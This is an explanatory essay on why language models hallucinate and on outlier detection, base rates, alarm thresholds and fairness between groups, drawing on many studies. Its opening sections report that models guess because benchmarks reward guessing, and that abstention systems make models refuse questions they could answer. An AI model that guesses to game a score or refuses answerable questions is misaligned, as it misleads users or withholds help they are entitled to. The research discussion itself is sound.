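Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model, which has had only the initial training on text, to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. But they argue that false statements are avoidable. A system that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors, though it would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense and useful to very few people.

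Models can also be trained further to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. They asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is the correct strategy on a test that awards one point for a right answer and none for anything else, because even a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

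They propose to state a confidence target *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, an error costs nine points. Answering with 80% confidence loses one point on average, and answering with 95% confidence gains half a point.

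Li's probes score both wrong answers and refusals as zero, so a cautious model can score lower than one that guesses. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Opus 4.8 only 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, so a hospital might well prefer Opus 4.8 despite its lower score.

Researchers disagree about whether better scoring would be enough. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives can reduce guessing but cannot give a model any grasp of what is true. That is right about unseen facts, since no scoring rule can supply a missing birthday. But to abstain, a model needs only a usable signal that its answer is uncertain. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training, which suggests that models can have such a signal. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and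 colleagues name both inability to recall and the incentive to guess as causes but do not measure how much each contributes. It therefore compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer.

Making a model abstain can also suppress correct answers, especially about rare facts. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a system for making three older models abstain. On 50 questions, the system cut the rate of unsupported answers to between 0% and 4%, but two of the models then refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. If a model's confidence is lowest on rare topics, a strict threshold will remove correct answers about those topics first. Someone who asks about an unusual disease may then get fewer useful answers as well as fewer false ones.

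Looking facts up avoids some of this conflict, because the model no longer has to store them. Smith and colleagues recommend it for topics too rare for reliable recall, and it works well for references, since a catalogue lists even those people rarely cite. Kalai and colleagues warn that a test that rewards guessing will still reward it whenever the search finds nothing. Searching the records also cannot help the 4.7% of hospital patients whose kind does not appear in them. The model has to recognise that such a patient is unfamiliar and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

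## Resisting outliers and noticing them

Statisticians usually treat sensitivity to outliers as a fault, because a few odd data points can pull an estimate away from the rest of the data. A doctor wants a model that is sensitive in a different sense, one that notices when a patient is unusual. An estimate that resists outliers often makes them easier to notice, though this works less reliably in learned models.

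### How far one reading can move an estimate

Suppose a river gauge reads 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 cm. The mean is 20 cm, which is higher than four of the five readings. The median, the middle value once the readings are in order, is 10 cm. If the last reading were 600 cm, the mean would be 128 cm and the median would still be 10 cm.

The influence function measures how strongly an estimate *T* reacts when a tiny share *ε* of the data moves to a point *x*:

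influence of *x* = limit of [*T*(data with a share *ε* moved to *x*) − *T*(original data)] / *ε*, as *ε* shrinks to zero

The influence of a point *x* on the mean is *x* minus the mean, so a more distant point always has more influence. For the median of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, the influence never exceeds about 1.25 in either direction. If 1% of these readings jump to 100 standard deviations above the centre, the mean moves by 1 standard deviation and the median by about 0.013. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that bounded influence means a little contamination can cause only limited bias.

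An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data you would have to replace to move its estimate arbitrarily far. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper on estimating future insurance claims, contrasts the mean, which a single bad point can ruin, with the median, which holds until about half the points are bad. With five readings, three would have to be wrong to move the median arbitrarily far. No estimator can be expected to cope when more than half the data are bad, because the good data then look like the outliers.

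The median resists outliers, but it is less precise than the mean on clean, normally distributed data. Its variance there is about 1.57 times the mean's, so it needs about 57% more readings for the same accuracy. On lopsided data, the median also estimates a different quantity from the mean. The river that stood at 1 m on nine days and 11 m on the tenth has a median level of 1 m and a mean of 2 m, so using the median as the average level would give a figure a metre too low.

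Some estimators compromise between the two. Huber's estimator treats nearby readings as the mean does but caps the influence of distant ones. With a typical cap, the 60 cm reading counts as though it were 12.8 cm, and the estimate is 10.6 cm. Tukey's bisquare gives a reading that far out no weight, so the estimate is 10 cm.

### Why the worst reading can look ordinary

A common rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of the five readings is 22.4 cm, so the last one lies only 40 / 22.4 = 1.79 standard deviations away. The rule would not flag it even at 600 cm, because the standard deviation would grow too and the reading would still lie 1.79 standard deviations from the mean.

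In fact, the rule could never flag anything in a sample of five. Let *d* be the largest deviation from the mean among *n* readings. All deviations add up to zero, so the other *n* − 1 must add up to −*d*. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal, and then add up to *d*²/(*n* − 1). The standard deviation *s* therefore satisfies

*s*² ≥ [*d*² + *d*²/(*n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1) = *d*² × *n*/(*n* − 1)²

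and so

*d*/*s* ≤ (*n* − 1)/√*n*

Shiffler published this limit in 1988. It is 1.79 standard deviations for five readings and exceeds three only when there are at least eleven. For the ten days of river levels it is 2.85, which is exactly how far the 11 m flood lies from the mean of 2 m, so the three-deviation rule would not have flagged the flood.

The median is a better starting point. The readings lie 1, 0, 0, 1 and 50 cm from the median of 10, and the median of those distances is 1 cm. Statisticians multiply this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data, and call the result the scaled median absolute deviation. The last reading lies 50 / 1.4826 ≈ 34 scaled deviations from the median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a nearly identical example, in which someone records a length of 6.31 as 63.1. The wrong value is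 again only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, but it is 1,277.5 scaled deviations from the median.

Outliers can distort a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it, which statisticians call masking. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows that masking is worse when there are several outliers. Among 20 readings, a single outlier can be up to 4.25 standard deviations from the mean, but two equal outliers can be at most 2.92, so a rule that flags readings more than three standard deviations away misses both. In 1986 Atkinson proposed fitting the data robustly first and then checking each suspicious point individually, according to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024).

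The same thing happens with fitted lines. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in a cluster against their surface temperature. Most of the stars follow an upward slope, but four giant stars are cool and very bright. Ordinary least squares tilts the line so far towards the giants that it slopes downwards, and the giants do not lie unusually far from it. Least trimmed squares chooses the line that minimises the sum of only the smallest squared errors, for instance the smallest half. That line follows the majority of the stars, so the giants lie far from it.

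Accuracy on common patterns can therefore help detect outliers. The robust line predicts the giants' brightness badly, so an astronomer can find them by their distance from the line. Robust fitting leaves these extreme values as recorded, whereas shrinkage would pull them towards the others.

Robust scores can also make the opposite error and flag good data, which is called swamping. More than half of the ten river levels are identical, so their median absolute deviation is zero, and a level one centimetre higher would get an infinite score.

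Deciding what to do with flagged outliers matters as much as fitting the model. The four giants are correct observations of a different type of star, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating outliers before deciding how to handle them. In *When Data Quality Issues Collide*, Dapaah and Grabowski (2025) examined 374 data sets used to predict software defects. They found that outliers were sometimes associated with better predictions where few of the inputs were irrelevant, so removing them automatically could have made the models worse.

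All of these methods look for points far from the majority. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, argue that the hardest anomalies to detect are rare ones that lie within the normal range. Suppose a gauge normally gives about 20 readings a month between 4.0 and 4.1 m, and this month it gives 60. No single reading is unusual, but there are far too many of them. Their method compares a whole batch of data with an anomaly-free reference batch and searches for small regions where the two differ. It then repeats the search on other anomaly-free batches to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. This can detect a change that no rule about single readings would find, but it requires a trustworthy reference batch.

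### When unfamiliar data look familiar

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. A detector scores each input and treats it as unfamiliar if the score is beyond a threshold set by the user. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

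A natural approach is to train a generative model, which learns how likely each possible input is, and to distrust inputs with low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this on small photographs. A model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 to encode pictures of house numbers. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of pictures it was trained on. Two other types of generative model did the same. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures.

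Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the smaller variance of the house-number pictures. An input can also have high likelihood without being typical. If a thousand independent gauges each follow a bell curve, the most likely single combination of readings is the one in which every gauge shows exactly its average. But on a real day some gauges read high and others low, so a thousand exactly average readings would almost certainly mean that the gauges had failed, yet a detector based on likelihood would rate them as the most normal readings possible.

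A better generative model does not necessarily detect outliers better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far below zero ranks higher values as more suspicious and reaches 92%, because the unfamiliar values happen to lie above the familiar ones. If they lay around −2, it would reach only 8%, so the example is no reason to prefer bad models. Detection depends on where the unfamiliar data lie, and a model of the familiar data contains no information about that.

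Classifiers have a different weakness, which is that training does not reward them for learning features that don't help separate their known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on its internal features could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs.

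To measure the best result any detector of this type could achieve, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. This gave it an advantage over real detectors, which never have examples of everything unfamiliar, but it still could not fully separate the two groups on a difficult test. Larger models did better, but the largest, which had learned from pictures collected across the internet, still left an error of more than 5%.

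Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its examples are well chosen. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of other pictures improved detection of unfamiliar ones on most tests, but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes by more than ten percentage points. If a hospital needs its model to work on images from a new scanner, training it to be less confident about anything new could reduce its accuracy on those images.

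### Rare cases mistaken for new kinds

The simplest outlier detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest class probability is low. But a low probability can also mean that a familiar input is difficult. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues found that such detectors separated these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

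Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured the confusion for 56 networks with the same design, trained on ImageNet in different ways. They compared unfamiliar pictures with familiar pictures that a network had labelled correctly and, separately, with familiar pictures it had mislabelled. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for three of their 21 detectors.

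| What the detector uses | Correctly labelled pictures vs unfamiliar | Wrongly labelled pictures vs unfamiliar | Correctly vs wrongly labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Distance to similar training pictures | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| Statistics from many layers of the network | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The detector based on class probability is good at finding the network's mistakes, so it confuses them with new kinds of picture. The detector based on many layers cannot find mistakes, but it detects unfamiliar pictures equally well whether or not the network can label the familiar ones correctly. A hospital might want both detectors, since a doctor should see patients the model has probably misdiagnosed as well as those with a disease that was not in its training data.

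Neither study compared common classes with rare ones, but the network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-LT mislabelled most images from rare classes. If it makes those mistakes with low confidence, a detector based on class probability will flag many valid images from rare classes as new classes.

### Whether better classifiers notice more

In 2021 the evidence seemed to show that networks that were more accurate on known classes were also better at spotting new ones. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and tested whether they could recognise the others as new. In one set-up, a network learned 20 classes and was tested on pictures from 180 others. Across the standard small data sets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for spotting new ones. On ImageNet, across networks of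 many different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. With better training methods, a simple detector also achieved the best published results on four of six tests.

Vaze and colleagues explain this correlation through calibration. A classifier trained with a suitable loss on unlimited data is calibrated, so its low-confidence answers are the most likely to be wrong. They infer that it should also have low confidence on a new class, but this does not follow, because the calibration covers only inputs from the known classes. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be 99% sure that an airplane is a dog. A likely alternative explanation is that better networks often learn richer features.

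Some later results agree with the correlation. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a data set of 3.1 million images for such tests, reports that reducing the training data lowered both accuracy and detection. Detection fell most for unfamiliar images that resembled the known classes. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), classifiers identified the movement a person was imagining from brain signals. The more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar signals, except with two of the detection methods.

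Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate networks were better at detecting outliers only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level achieved by the standard version of their network. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. They describe this as a decline, but it is so slight on average that "no further improvement" would be a fairer summary. Some detectors did get much worse, including two of the best performers on the standard network. Those two rely on particular patterns of activity inside the network, and some modern training methods change these patterns by blending pictures together or softening the labels.

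The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Vaze and colleagues compared networks of different designs and sizes, and larger networks may have both higher accuracy and better features. Krumpl and colleagues kept the design fixed, so any accuracy above the standard level came from training methods alone. Most of their networks below that level had been trained adversarially, which makes a network more resistant to deliberately altered pictures but less accurate on unaltered ones. A network that labels its known classes badly is probably also poor at detecting outliers, but a few extra points of accuracy from a new training method are not evidence that a network will detect more of them.

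The detector also has to fit the network. The type of unfamiliar picture explained 34% of the variation in Krumpl and colleagues' results. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, more than the network or the detector did alone. Anyone who replaces a network with a more accurate one should therefore test the detector again.

### Small groups as outliers

An outlier detector can also flag people because they belong to a small group. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, studied this for systems that flag people as risky, such as those used in fraud detection and policing. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of truly risky members. Each person had five features related to risk, five related only to group membership and five related to neither. They call a detector fair if its flags depend only on the features related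 to risk.

They then distorted the data in four ways. They removed members of one group at random, removed only its risky members, made its measurements noisier, or gave some members a false group and matching features. All four detectors they tested, including one designed to be fair, became unfair under some of these distortions, though the distortions that affected them most varied by detector.

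A calculation with their simulated figures shows how removing people at random can have this effect. On a feature related only to group membership, one group averages 5 and the other 20, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 80% of the second group is missing, leaving 200 people in it. The mean of everyone is then 7.5 and the standard deviation about 5.7. An ordinary member of the smaller group lies about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-deviation rule flags almost nobody. The same person lies about 11 scaled median absolute deviations from the median, so the robust rule flags the entire group.

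The robust rule correctly flags these people as different from the majority, as it did the giant stars. But their difference has nothing to do with risk, so the rule is less fair here because it exposes outliers better. Removing the group label from the data would not prevent this, because the other features still reveal the group. Using only features related to risk would prevent it, but someone would have to know which features those are.

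Ding and colleagues also point out that groups can differ in size, spread or variety even when the data is collected properly. A detector that applies one standard of normality to everyone can then treat a group unfairly, even when every record is accurate. Collecting better data is therefore not always enough, and fair treatment may require a detector that compares people with others like them.

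### The ozone readings of 1983

People often cite the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole as a warning against discarding outliers. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to the familiar story, NASA's software had thrown out the low readings as errors, and the agency found the hole only when it rechecked its data after the British paper.

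The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard a version of the story that blamed robust statistics, so he wrote to NASA to check. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes the reply from Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the ozone data. McPeters wrote that the software never threw data away. It flagged values below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 mm thick) as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. He traced the myth to a colleague who had not worked on the data at the time and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

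The flag reflected a limit on what the software could handle, not a robust fit. Bhartia and McPeters explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the satellite measured ultraviolet light, and the software worked out the amount of ozone by comparing the measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. These profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process values far outside that range. Bhartia and McPeters say this caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. The popular story is therefore partly right. The software kept the measurements but did not accept the low values as good data until the team added profiles for lower totals.

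Contrary to the story, the team did notice the low ozone readings. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team reached the data for October 1983 in the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters give June, McPeters's letter mentions July, and *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) gives August. All three dates are well before the British paper. The team investigated because the number of flags for low ozone had suddenly jumped. The instrument makes about 50 million measurements a year, so a few bad ones are normal, but a large cluster over one continent needed an explanation.

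The team rightly checked the satellite readings against a second source. The only station data then available came from the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units while the satellite showed less than 180. The South Pole readings were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but the disagreement made the team more cautious about its own correct data. In October 1984 the station sent new readings that agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

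In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, Farman said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. His objection deserves some weight because the NASA accounts come from people defending their own work. But the December 1984 conference summary is hard to explain if nobody had looked.

A correct second measurement existed at Halley. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values there. The letter went to the wrong centre, and there is no record that it reached the team with the satellite data. Halley's readings were also missing from the international archive that the team used for its check.

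## Base rates, alarm thresholds and fairness between groups

NASA's software flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units. A higher limit would have given the team more good readings to check, and a lower one might have let the first signs of the hole pass without a flag. The best limit for an alarm depends on how rare the event is and how much harm each kind of error does. When an alarm is used to judge people, it also matters which people the errors affect.

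### A good test for a rare disease

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate (the share of healthy people who test positive) of 5%. Testing 100,000 people would give the following results.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| No disease | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct rejections | 99,900 |
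| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 positive results are correct, so the test's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is about 1.8%. The false alarm ratio is the other 98.2%. People often confuse this ratio with the false positive rate of 5%, because both are calculated from the same 4,995 false alarms. The ratio is their share of everyone who tested positive, while the rate is their share of everyone who is healthy, so only the ratio changes with the base rate. If 10% of the people had the disease, the same test would give 9,000 hits and 4,500 false alarms, and two in three positive results would be correct.

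The test gives 5,005 people the wrong result, which makes it 95% accurate. A model that labels everyone healthy makes 100 errors and is 99.9% accurate, although its hit rate is zero. Accuracy counts a missed disease and an unnecessary follow-up as one error each. Because there are 999 healthy people for every sick one, accuracy mostly measures how often a model is right about healthy people.

The test is still informative. A positive result raises a person's risk from 0.1% to 1.8%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.01%. A doctor who reports these two figures is giving calibrated forecasts. But both are far below 50%, so anyone who always predicts the more likely outcome will say "no" whatever the test result. To decide whom to follow up, the doctor also needs to know how harmful each kind of error is.

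### Where to set the alarm

Let *p* be the probability of disease, and measure the cost of each error relative to the right decision. Raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and staying silent costs *p* × (cost of a miss). The alarm is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

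If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. In the screening example, following up positive results is worthwhile once a miss is more than 55.5 times as bad as a false alarm (4,995 / 90). Following up negative results as well is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 9,490 times as bad.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. If reweighting has inflated the forecasts, a threshold based on the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases will flag many patients whose true risk is below it.

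The same software can have very different error rates at different alarm thresholds. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies of software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), pooled the software's errors at several thresholds. From the lowest threshold to the highest, the proportion of false positives fell from 71.8% to 10.8%, while the proportion of false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%.

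### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory treats an observer's ability to tell events from non-events separately from their willingness to raise an alarm. In its simplest version, each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, *x*. In a test for a disease, *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 for healthy people and mean *d′* for sick people, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. The observer raises an alarm when *x* exceeds a threshold.

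The distance *d′* measures discrimination. The criterion *c* measures response bias, and is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold. Both follow from the error rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false positive rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the value with that proportion of the standard normal distribution below it. For the screening test, *z*(0.90) = 1.28 and *z*(0.05) = −1.64, so *d′* is 2.93 and *c* is 0.18. A positive *c* means that the observer leans towards "no".

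An observer with *c* = 0 has no response bias, which is yet another sense of "unbiased". The threshold then lies exactly halfway between the two averages, and the miss rate equals the false positive rate. This sounds even-handed, but it is rarely the best policy. The ratio of the two normal curves shows that evidence *x* is exp[*d′* × (*x* − *d′*/2)] times as likely to come from a sick person as from a healthy one. Multiplying by the odds of disease gives the updated odds, and the cost rule says to raise an alarm when these exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for the threshold gives

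best *c* = (1/*d′*) × ln(odds against the event × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This is zero only if misses are worse than false alarms by exactly enough to offset the rarity of the event. With odds of 999 to 1 against the disease, an observer with no response bias is best only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows what happens among the 100,000 people when the threshold moves and *d′* stays at 2.93. The last column counts each miss as 100 false alarms.

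| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response bias (*c* = 0) | 7.2 | 7,163 | 7,170 | 7,900 |
| The test as described (*c* = 0.18) | 10 | 4,995 | 5,005 | 6,000 |
| Best if a miss costs 100 times as much (*c* = 0.79) | 24.9 | 1,222 | 1,247 | 3,700 |
| Best if the errors cost the same (*c* = 2.36) | 81.5 | 6.6 | 88 | 8,200 |
| Always "no" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

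The unbiased observer finds about 18 more patients than the observer in the third row, but sets off nearly 6,000 more false alarms. At the most accurate threshold, the observer misses more than four patients in five. Neither result measures the observer's ability, because discrimination is the same in the first four rows.

### Why people miss rare targets

People shift their thresholds as targets become rarer, without being told to. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched crowded displays a little like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

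In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the test with 20 people, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food. Ten of them could not change their answers. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Their false positive rate was 0.70% when tools were most common and 0.06% when they were rarest. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a *d′* of about 3.74 in both conditions, while *c* rises from 0.59 to 1.37. When tools were rare, these observers could still tell them from other objects equally well, but were more reluctant to report one.

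An ideal observer would have become more reluctant too. According to the formula, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 2% should raise *c* by ln(49) / 3.74 ≈ 1.04, however harmful each type of error is, as long as the harms stay the same. The observers raised it by 0.78, so they don't appear to have overreacted to rarity, though the calculation is rough because it uses group averages and a handful of false alarms. If misses are very harmful, their mistake was to be too reluctant at every base rate.

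The other ten people could press a key to correct their previous answer. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the usual key. The measures *d′* and *c* summarise a pattern of errors without explaining it, so hasty key presses and cautious judgements can produce the same values. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect explained misses in radiology, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

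A later study in a working hospital counts against that doubt. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from 0.3% to about 1%. Each test case went to one radiologist, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case was not a real patient's. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

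Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply a *c* of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. They also imply a *d′* of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, but with so few cases that difference could easily be due to chance as well.

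The two settings differed in more than the base rate, so the study cannot prove that rarity caused the misses. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed they were examining real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. They add that caution about rare events is usually sensible, for example when someone thinks they have seen a flying saucer. Screening is an exception because missing a cancer is so harmful.

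*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criteria for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell whether a target was present. The shift was larger when observers learned after every display whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that "no" was correct. Radiologists seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect in hospitals. The average may also be too high because small studies reported larger shifts, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

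*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy. When misses do rise, there may be several causes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in its experiment to lapses of attention, which no choice of threshold would prevent.

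A category can also include kinds of item that are much rarer than the category as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, who studied the data, points out that cancer may be present in up to 1% of mammograms, while any particular sign of it is ten times rarer.

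*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that a short burst of displays with many targets and full feedback made observers more willing to report the rare targets that followed. Most other methods the researchers tried had failed.

### When a computer reads the image too

Software that flags suspicious images divides them into two sets with different base rates. In the screening example, 1.8% of the flagged people have the disease, compared with 0.01% of the others. A human reader who knows this will be less inclined to find anything in the unflagged images.

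Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied this with 152 people who were not radiologists. Each viewed 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained an artificially inserted cancer. A simulated computer aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. Participants had to confirm every answer, so they could correct slips of the kind Fleck and Mitroff found. They still missed more cancers when the computer had not flagged the image, and raised more false alarms when it had.

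Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but some of it is good use of the information. A flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer (20 out of 110), compared with 5% for the others (10 out of 190). An ideal reader would also need more evidence to report a cancer in an unflagged image, and so would miss more of the cancers there. Without a comparison group that worked unaided, we can't tell from the experiments whether participants relied on the flags more than an ideal reader would.

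The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged images was also wider when every image carried a message, including "Cancer Absent", than when only suspicious images did. Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when they saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. When the message on suspicious images was "Cancer Likely" and the rest had none, participants missed more cancers on flagged images than on unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

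In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people matching faces also did much worse when the computer's advice was wrong. The paper cites early evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.

Such errors do not make the software harmful on balance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include many that screening missed. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93 (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading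 for interval cancer rate*, 2026). This was enough to conclude that AI support was not appreciably worse. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the software did not flag them, but if so, other gains made up for it.

### Errors that cancel between groups

The examples so far used one base rate for the whole population. Now suppose that some event, such as an illness or an arrest, will happen to 100 of the 1,000 people in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. A model that cannot tell the groups apart gives everyone a risk of 20%. Its average error is zero, and it is calibrated, because the event happens to 400 of the 2,000 people. But it overstates the risk in group A by 10 percentage points and understates it in group B by the same amount.

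When the groups differ in size, the error is larger for the smaller one. If group A had 9,000 members and group B had 1,000, the calibrated forecast for everyone would be 12%, which is 2 percentage points too high for group A and 18 too low for group B.

The obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group, or to require that an alarm be equally trustworthy in both. Neither makes the groups' error rates equal. In a group with base rate *p*, hits make up a share *p* × (1 − miss rate) of all members, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × (false positive rate). By the definition of precision, there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms for every hit. Putting these together gives

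false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to show why several reasonable standards of fairness conflict. Suppose a better model has 60% precision and a 60% hit rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
| Hits | 60 | 180 |
| Misses | 40 | 120 |
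| False alarms | 40 | 120 |
| People without the event | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 17.1% |

Among people who will never experience the event, those in group B are almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in group A. This can happen even when the model is well designed. When the base rates differ, precision, miss rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the model makes no false alarms or detects nothing.

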